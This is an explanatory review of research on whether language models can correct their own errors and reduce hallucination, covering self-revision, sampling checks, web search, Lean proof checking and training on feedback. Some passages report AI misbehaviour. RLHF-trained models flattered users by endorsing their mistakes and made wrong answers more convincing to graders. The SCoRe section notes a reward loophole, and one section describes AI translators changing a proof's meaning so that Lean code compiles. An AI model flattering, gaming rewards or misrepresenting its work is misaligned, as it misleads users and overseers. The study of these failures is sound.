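1. M writes a first draft, y₀.
2. M reads x and the current draft yₜ and writes feedback, fₜ.
3. The loop stops if the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds.
4. Otherwise, M reads x and all the drafts and feedback so far, writes yₜ₊₁, and returns to step 2.

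The prompts contain examples of specific feedback, such as a comment that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n is slow, with a suggestion to use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead.

With this procedure, GPT-4's score for writing a text that includes 20 to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue, the refined reply won 74.6% of comparisons and the first draft won 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues count the difference, 49.2 points, as the gain, but a refined reply no better than the draft would have won about half the comparisons. GPT-4 was also judging its own work. In school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems.

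*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent attempt a task several times. After each failed attempt, a model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the agent reads its last few notes before trying again. In a text game with household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, a rule flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials.

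For questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the signal came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. The agent knew which answers to change, so this isn't self-correction in the narrow sense. The notes still helped, since agents that retried without them never solved a question they had failed at first.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for reducing factual errors. The model drafts a response, writes questions that would check its claims, answers them, and uses the answers to revise the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born, so the final list leaves her out. The method worked better when the model answered the questions without seeing the draft, because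 a model that sees its earlier errors tends to repeat them. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, which models tend to answer with "yes".

The method relies on the model being more accurate when it answers separate questions than when it writes a draft. On questions like the one about politicians, about 17% of the names that Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Verification cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

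Results were better for biographies. The share of supported claims rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These figures imply that the check removed about half of the unsupported claims (from roughly 7.3 to 3.5) but few of the supported ones (from roughly 9.3 to 8.8).

Self-verification can't remove an error that the model also makes when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, self-verification may confirm wrong answers unless it has outside data.

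### Without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated earlier experiments with and without access to the correct answers. With access, the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was right, so revision could never spoil one. These are some of the accuracy figures, in percent:

| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With the answer key |
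|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Most of the rise from 75.8% to 89.7% could come from the answer key alone. Each common-sense question has five options. A program told that its first choice was wrong could guess at random from the other four and, if that guess was also wrong, from the remaining three. On average, this would correct half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy to 87.9% without any reasoning.

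GPT-4's smaller losses could be due to chance, because the researchers tested it on only 200 questions per set, so a two-point drop is four questions. GPT-3.5's drop on common sense, over 1,221 questions, is far too large to be chance. The prompt may explain part of that drop, because it told the model to find problems with its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to work out the cost of eating two yogurts a day for 30 days when four yogurts cost $5. It correctly answered $75, but on review it labelled that answer a mistake. When the prompt only asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answers, its accuracy in maths fell just slightly, from 91.5% to 91.0%.

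Huang and colleagues also argued that comparisons in earlier work were unfair. Revision uses several model calls, so it should be compared with a method that uses the same number. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated school maths problems, exchanging and revising their answers, they scored 83.0% after nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

In some tests, the instructions for the first draft were also worse than those for the revision. In the test where the model had to include given words, the original prompt did not clearly require all of them, and the feedback then identified the missing ones. When the original prompt clearly required every word, GPT-3.5's first drafts included 81.8% of them, and revising lowered that to 75.1%.

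Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found such flaws throughout the literature. Some experiments used correct answers to guide the revision. Others started from weak drafts, for example by asking models to remove harmful content from text without first asking them to write harmless text. They argue that a fair test starts from the best first answer the model can give with the same information.

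By that standard, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to write. They make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. Listing politicians is one such task because a model can check each name separately. The Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, is another because a single calculation confirms a solution.

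Kamoi and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is getting reliable feedback, because models usually revise well when they have it. Gladys Tyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by separating the ability to find mistakes from the ability to fix them. Models were poor at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning, but much better at fixing it when given its location.

### Fixing and breaking

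Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then revises its answers, fixing 20% of the wrong ones and breaking 10% of the right ones. It fixes 4 and breaks 8, so accuracy falls to 76%, even though the model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If a is the initial accuracy, f the share of wrong answers fixed and b the share of right answers broken, then

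change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

Revision helps only if the model's starting accuracy a is below f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers it corrects and b is the share of right answers it makes wrong. In this example, that threshold is 67%. The same revision would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 55%. For a model that starts at 80%, f has to be more than four times b, and at 95% more than 19 times, so better models need much more reliable revision to improve.

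The largest gain in Zhang's school maths results was Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%. The model corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. With the same rates, a model starting at 80% would have fallen to about 72%. Llama's low starting score also suggests that the first attempt gave it little room to work through the problems, which would be another case of a weak draft.

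### Comparing several samples

A program can also check a model's answer by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) did this in *SelfCheckGPT* for biographies written by GPT-3, generating one main text at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1. A model then judged whether each sample supported each sentence of the main text. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 5 samples supported "Noether was born in 1884" and 15 did not, the sentence would score 0.75, a strong sign of hallucination.

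The researchers tested the method on 1,908 sentences, 73% of which contained an error. It scored 93.4 on a standard measure of detection, where random guessing scores 73 and perfect detection scores 100. Detection based on the probabilities GPT-3 had given its own tokens scored between 81 and 88, depending on how the researchers combined them. The method's ratings of whole passages correlated with human ratings at 0.78. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the judge compared the text with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples.

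Semantic entropy condenses the disagreement into one number. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect confabulations. A program samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "1882" and "She was born in 1882" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose six of ten answers give Noether's birth year as 1882, three as 1884 and one as 1880. Then

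H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Other questions might give these results:

| Question | Ten answers | H |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Noether's year of birth | 1882 six times, 1884 three times, 1880 once | 0.90 |
| Noether's birthplace | Erlangen ten times | 0 |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Yes ten times | 0 |

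When a model has no information about a birthday, each sample is a fresh guess. If all dates are equally likely, two guesses agree once in 365 tries. But if the model has learned a myth from its training text, its weights favour that myth in every sample. The samples show how strongly the model favours an answer, but they don't show whether it is true. This is why the false answer about the Great Wall gets the same entropy as the true one about Erlangen.

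Requiring agreement can also discard right answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, a second sample will contradict a correct first answer 40% of the time. Kalai and colleagues measured this loss when they made models abstain after two inconsistent answers. The overconfidence that post-training can cause also weakens the signal. When a model gives 1882 a probability of 0.95, the entropy is only about 0.2, whether or not the answer is right.

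A system can use disagreement among sampled answers to decide when to abstain, but it needs another method to find a better answer. Majority voting works if the right answer is already the most common. Suppose there is only one plausible wrong answer and the system takes a majority vote of three independent samples. If each sample is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

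### Training a model to revise

Models prompted to correct themselves had mostly not been trained to do so. Kamoi and colleagues found that training could teach this skill, but it usually required a lot of feedback data. Several of the methods they reviewed trained models to imitate more than 100,000 examples of feedback from people or stronger models. To reduce the need for such data, a model can write its own feedback and be trained only on the feedback that led to a better answer.

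SCoRe, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own answers. The model makes two attempts at each problem, and the reward includes a bonus when the second attempt corrects a wrong first answer. Without the bonus, the model could get the full reward by improving its first answer and repeating it on the second attempt. A model trained this way needs no outside information when it revises, but the training depends on problems with known answers.

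Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 recheck their work without a second prompt, although DeepSeek never rewarded rechecking directly. Probe results from Boppana and colleagues suggest that much of this backtracking is genuine. Such backtracking is the clearest break with the early results, because the model can correct a bad step before it gives its first answer.

Rechecking is less dependable for facts. On HalluHard's legal questions, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Opus 4.5. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models became less accurate as self-correction continued beyond some point.

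### Newer models, mixed results

In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (November 2025), Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues tested six models on open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with up to five rounds of revision. The most capable model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two, but accuracy then levelled off or fell as the models drifted from the question and changed right answers to wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers seldom changed, whether they were right or wrong.

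Models aren't that stable on all multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on the five-option questions about common sense. The wording of the request probably explains some of the difference. Rahmani and colleagues told the models only to review their previous responses, whereas Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more recent models and found that self-correction improved results on average on every benchmark. The largest gains were on satisfiability problems, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a long logical formula is true. Finding such a setting is hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini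 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100%. Two language models also rated the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark for how easily a solver could verify the answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain from revision.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, are less convincing. Haiku's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but revision made 77% of its right answers wrong and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so Haiku may have been replacing one guess with another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2%, changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. If it had started at 80%, the same rates would have lowered its score by more than 18 points.

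Zhang's study is the broadest, with 29 open-weight models and 82 combinations of model and task. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in these cases:

| Task | Combinations with lower accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 20 of 28 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 10 of 28 |
| Inferring causes from correlations (Corr2Cause) | 9 of 26 |

Revision lowered accuracy in fewer than half of the combinations, so the claim that it consistently lowers reasoning accuracy is out of date. Some of the models that gained had been trained on reasoning. On school maths, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers and broke only 4.2% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 86.0%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, fixed 27 answers and broke 31. That result is weak evidence of the model's full ability, because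 about half of its first chains reached a limit of 1,024 tokens before finishing.

Other early findings have held up better. Models still struggle to judge answers that are hard to verify, and the wording of the request still matters. In a test of 11 models on BoolQ, all five of Zhang's revision prompts lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change broke more additional answers than they fixed. The newer gains also do not show whether revision is worth the extra computation, because Stav and colleagues did not compare it with voting among the same number of answers.

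A system can revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide from the first response whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate prevented the entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that all the test questions were separate from the training data. The gates also learned from questions with known answers, so deciding when to revise still depended partly on information from outside the model.

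## How much does outside evidence help at the time of answering?

Rereading its own answer gives a model no new information about a birthday that was missing from its training text, but a search engine can supply the date. For other tasks, an interpreter can run a program and a proof checker can test a proof.

### Researching a finished draft

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system that checks a draft against the web. A language model called PaLM does most of the work, with a different prompt for each step:

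1. PaLM reads the draft and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. Google Search returns five pages for each question. The system cuts them into four-sentence extracts, and a separate model picks the most relevant one.
3. PaLM works out which answer the draft implies and which answer the extract implies, and judges whether they agree.
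4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites them. The system rejects very large edits.

One example in the prompts is a draft that says a sleeper's nostrils switch about every 45 minutes. The question "How often do your nostrils switch?" leads to an article that gives the interval as two hours, so the edit changes only the number.

RARR uses its questions to split the draft into claims. Other methods, including one that *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares with RARR, split the text explicitly. The form of the query also affects what evidence a search finds. One draft said that California produces the most peaches. A search for the whole sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

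Gao and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Attribution is the share of sentences that human raters judged the evidence to support fully. Preservation measures how much of the draft survives:

preservation = I × (1 − characters changed / length of the draft)

Here, I is 1 if the edit keeps the draft's intent and 0 if it doesn't, and the score can't go below 0. Correcting 1884 to 1882 in "Emmy Noether was born in Erlangen in 1884." changes one character out of 42, so preservation is 98%. The second score is needed because an editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the draft with a copy of the source.

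The table compares RARR with EFEC, an older editor trained on Wikipedia passages, on 150 test passages of each type (all figures in percent):

| Draft | Attribution before | After RARR | Preservation, RARR | After EFEC | Preservation, EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 48.3 | 10.4 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 51.7 | 3.8 |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 48.7 | 23.7 |

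EFEC scored higher on attribution largely because it cut passages down to a single sentence, which is easier to support. RARR kept the text but left more than half of the sentences without full support. Full support would not have required a complete rewrite, since Gao and colleagues reached full attribution with a preservation score of 88% when they edited 30 of the factual answers by hand.

### Taking the search engine away

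RARR's scores measure whether a source supports the text, not whether the text is true. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) measured whether answers were correct. They prompt a model to say what is wrong with its answer and let it search Google while it writes the critique. The model then revises the answer, for up to three rounds.

They also ran the procedure without the search engine. The prompt stayed the same, so the model had to make up the search results itself. These are ChatGPT's scores on 500 questions from each of three sets, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key:

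| Questions | First answer | Revised with search | Revised without search | With search, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigNQ) | 51.8 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 72.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 80.9 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32.7 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 44.3 |

Search accounted for most of the improvement. With search, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, gained at least five points on all three sets. Without search, its score fell slightly on two of them.

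Searching improved the trivia score by only 2.2 points, or 11 questions out of 500. Taking the most common of ten independent answers did slightly better than searching, scoring 75.4%.

Answers still need checking when the model searches before giving them. Gou and colleagues also tested ReAct, in which the model searches while it reasons. On trivia, ChatGPT scored 63.7% with ReAct, nine points below its score without search. Checking the ReAct answers with CRITIC raised the score to 75.5%. Earlier research cited by Gao and colleagues found that models sometimes ignore the documents they are given, contradict them or add claims that aren't in them, which may explain why searching isn't enough.

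### Right answers lost to the check

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a check corrects 50% of the wrong answers but makes 2% of the right ones wrong. The formula in Zhang's study of self-revision gives 10 answers corrected and 1.6 made wrong, so accuracy rises to 88.4%.

The last column of the CRITIC table gives a rough idea of how close a real system came to those rates. In that test, the researchers used the answer key to revise only wrong answers, so no right answer could break. On the ambiguous questions, accuracy rose by 17.8 points, compared with 10.2 when ChatGPT revised everything. The missing 7.6 points are roughly the right answers it spoiled. The same subtraction works for the other sets:

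| Questions | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Result for a model that starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 37% | 15% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 8% | 79.5% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 12% | 73.7% |

At these rates, a check that helped ChatGPT in 2023 would make a model that starts at 80% slightly or considerably worse. The rates may differ for current systems, since a better model would probably also read the evidence better. Exact matching also counts some correct rewordings as broken. Still, the calculation shows that a search tool alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

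A system can also withdraw a doubtful answer instead of rewriting it. If the check with the 50% and 2% rates only withdrew answers, 78.4 right answers and 10 wrong ones would remain out of every 100. About 89% of those would be right, almost the same as with rewriting, but the user would get about 12 fewer answers. Withdrawal makes sense when the evidence casts doubt on a claim without supplying a replacement.

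### Errors that remain with search

Sometimes the search finds nothing useful. RARR did best with claims about a particular person, film or event, and worse with general ones. For "Video games require electricity", it tended to find pages on related topics, probably because few people write down something so obvious. RARR usually keeps a claim that it can't support. That is reasonable for the claim about video games, but it also leaves hallucinations in text that has been checked.

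A source can also be wrong or out of date. If an encyclopedia misprints Noether's birth year as 1884, a faithful editor will put the error into a correct draft, and attribution will rise. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for this reason.

In other cases, the model misreads an accurate source. One draft correctly named NBC as the network that aired *In the Heat of the Night* from 1988. The search found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. The agreement check in step 3 prevents some of these mistakes. When the researchers removed it, the system used a general statement about ships' ballast water spreading marine species to rewrite a claim about how one starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef.

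Correcting a fact can also break the reasoning around it. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, a model answered that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one. RARR found that he has four fingers on each hand and corrected the number but not the conclusion. This removed the hallucination, but the conclusion no longer followed. When PaLM answered questions using the revised text, its accuracy rose by about 5% on factual questions but fell slightly on questions that needed a chain of reasoning.

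With current models, the most common problem is that the cited source is real but doesn't support the claim. On HalluHard's research questions, this problem accounted for at least 88% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failed claims with web search, and at least 76% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because paper titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text.

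Search helped unevenly in HalluHard's law and medicine results, which are for general models with ordinary web search. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 assessment of specialised legal research tools, but they didn't test such tools themselves. A tool that searches a curated collection of cases could do better because it avoids unreliable web pages, but it could still misread a judgment.

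### A second model to check the citations

A separate model can open each cited source and judge whether it supports the claim. Such checkers are already very good at the easier half of the job, which is checking that the source exists and matches its description. The HalluHard judge agreed with the human verdict on this 97% of the time, and an OpenAI model with web search agreed 98% of the time. The two human annotators agreed with each other only 93.5% of the time before they settled on a joint verdict. On whether the source supports the claim, the OpenAI model agreed with the human verdict 84.9% of the time, three points below the HalluHard judge, which cost about a third as much to run.

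Fan and colleagues used their judge to measure errors, not to remove them. Suppose a developer used a similar judge as a filter, and it misjudged 12% of both supported and unsupported claims:

| Draft of 100 claims | Unsupported claims removed | Supported claims removed | Unsupported share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsupported | 44 | 6 | 12% |
| 5 unsupported | 4.4 | 11.4 | 0.7% |

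The filter is clearly worth using on the poor draft, but on the good one it discards more than two sound claims for each unsound one. A developer might accept that loss when the claim is about a drug dose. For most other purposes, it would be better to have a person or a slower, more careful model recheck the claims the judge flags.

### Running the program

Code seems to need less interpretation than a web page because a computer can run it. In a second experiment, Gou and colleagues had models write short programs to solve mathematics problems. The interpreter returned any error message and the final value, and the model could revise the program up to four times.

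With feedback from the interpreter, ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% on school mathematics and from 75% to 89% on problems about tables. Without the interpreter, it still reached 77% and 87%, so most of the improvement came from rereading the code. text-davinci-003 improved slightly on school mathematics with the interpreter and got slightly worse without it, but on a set of simpler word problems its score fell from 84.0% to 80.7% either way. Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial for consistent improvement, but their results support this much better for factual questions than for programs.

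The likely reason is that the interpreter provided little information about correctness. It reports an error when a program uses an undefined variable, but a program that adds two prices when it should multiply them runs without an error and returns a plausible number. Tests can catch that mistake by comparing the result with the correct value, but somebody has to know that value for at least a few cases.

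### Unique Games in Lean

A proof checker is stricter. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. The checker can expose errors that specialists missed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean.

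On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an internal model, on 372 open problems. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but not all, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned in the repository, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". It soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for the value of Lean, since more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

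One of the results with a Lean version is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it as a claim about satisfying many constraints at once, which can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture concerns two small numbers, ε and δ. However small they are, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell these two cases apart:

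- Some assignment of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints.
- No assignment satisfies more than a share δ of them.

NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the release, reported that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with irrelevant citations and a strange recursive construction at its centre. A referee might have needed months to decide whether to believe it, but Lean can check the formal proof however confusing the paper is.

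If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. This guarantee depends on the checker being correct, and Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

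Lean does not certify the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning to get code that compiles. They argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the written one. Such a mismatch doesn't make a theorem false if its formal statement is right. It resembles an unfaithful chain of thought with a correct answer, and it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper why the theorem is true.

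People also have to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as well-formed but reject any proof of it.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. If someone wrote the Unique Games Conjecture with ε fixed at one half, instead of letting it be arbitrarily small, Lean could accept a proof of a much weaker theorem. Something similar happened in OpenAI's mathematical physics work on quantum Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the physicists who reviewed the work, report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*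 that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

Sometimes the Lean code covers only part of a paper. According to Xena, of 290 theorems in the October release that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the main result.

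Checking a statement can take minutes or months. The formal statement of another result in the release, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer see little room for manipulation (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. In November, the Xena blogger saw no reason to expect failures, but noted that people still hadn't done the checks for many of the papers.

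Formal proof can't settle most of what people ask a chatbot. Someone could write "Emmy Noether was born in 1882" in the proof language Lean, but could prove it only by assuming her date of birth, and would still need an encyclopedia to check that assumption.

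## Does training on feedback reduce hallucination?

Training on feedback reduces hallucination when the feedback penalises false answers more than "I don't know", but other kinds of feedback have made models hallucinate more. Unlike a search engine or proof checker, which corrects one answer at a time, training can make an error rarer in every later conversation.

### Learning from people's preferences

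The reward model in RLHF learns which answers raters preferred, not which answers were true. It usually does so by fitting a score s to each answer, so that

P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

Suppose raters choose a confident "Noether was born in 1884" over "I'm not sure" three times out of four. The reward model learns to score the false answer higher than "I'm not sure" by ln 3 (about 1.1), and reinforcement learning then makes the false answer more probable. If the raters had looked up the date, the same procedure would have made that answer less probable.

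Early results were mixed. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the prompt. The model trained with RLHF made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a version trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, without rankings, made up information less often than the RLHF model.

Raters can also reward answers that agree with the user. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake above a correct one. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people with limited time grade a model's answers before and after RLHF. The training did not make the model more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text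 and by 18 on programming tasks.

The problem remains when a language model replaces the raters. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B on another model's ratings of overall quality, from 0 to 10. The share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1.

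### Training on facts

In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues replaced general ratings with a factuality score. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a model with 7 billion parameters and scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Another version used the model's own confidence in each claim, so it needed no reference text. They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one and needs no separate reward model. The resulting model's error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF.

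The model in that study learned from answers it had written itself. Training a model to imitate correct answers from elsewhere can increase hallucination. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more often it hallucinated about things it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided much of this damage. Examples with new facts probably increase hallucination by teaching a model to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

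Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report results in *TruthRL* that fit this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate correct answers to factual questions, then tested it on four sets of questions without giving it any documents. Its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%.

Training on mathematics can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on problems altered to have no answer. In one, the task was to find which number someone had erased from a run of consecutive whole numbers, but the altered version left out the first number in the run. A trained model assumed there had been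 18 numbers and answered 37. Each of the four models declined at most 2% of such problems.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the models declined between 73% and 90% of the test problems, though the smallest declined only 1%. The change lowered accuracy only slightly on most ordinary mathematics, but by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

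The tendency to decline carried over to factual questions. One model went from declining 9% to 99% of a set of unanswerable questions, which included "where are all aliens located?" The tests with answerable questions covered only mathematics, so the results don't show whether the model would still answer an ordinary factual question, such as one about Noether.

### A reward with three outcomes

Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmark scores also applies to training rewards. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly and a right answer earns 1 point, a guess earns 0.1 points on average when a wrong answer earns 0, but −0.8 when a wrong answer loses 1 point. Abstaining earns 0 either way.

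Wei and colleagues included such a penalty in TruthRL: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Like DeepSeek, they sampled a group of attempts at each question and calculated each attempt's advantage within the group. Suppose ten attempts at a hard question include one right answer, five wrong ones and four abstentions, while ten attempts at an easier question include six right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. The advantages are:

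| Attempt | Hard question, reward only for right answers | Hard question, three outcomes | Easier question, three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +3.00 | +2.11 | +0.75 |
| Abstains | −0.33 | +0.60 | −0.50 |
| Wrong | −0.33 | −0.90 | −1.75 |

If only right answers are rewarded, training discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. If abstentions instead score midway between right and wrong answers, training encourages abstention when the model's wrong answers to a question outnumber its right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true, so nobody has to label in advance which questions are too hard for the model.

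Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and supplied retrieved documents with each. Results on new questions from that set, in percent, were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Reward only for right answers | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three outcomes | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

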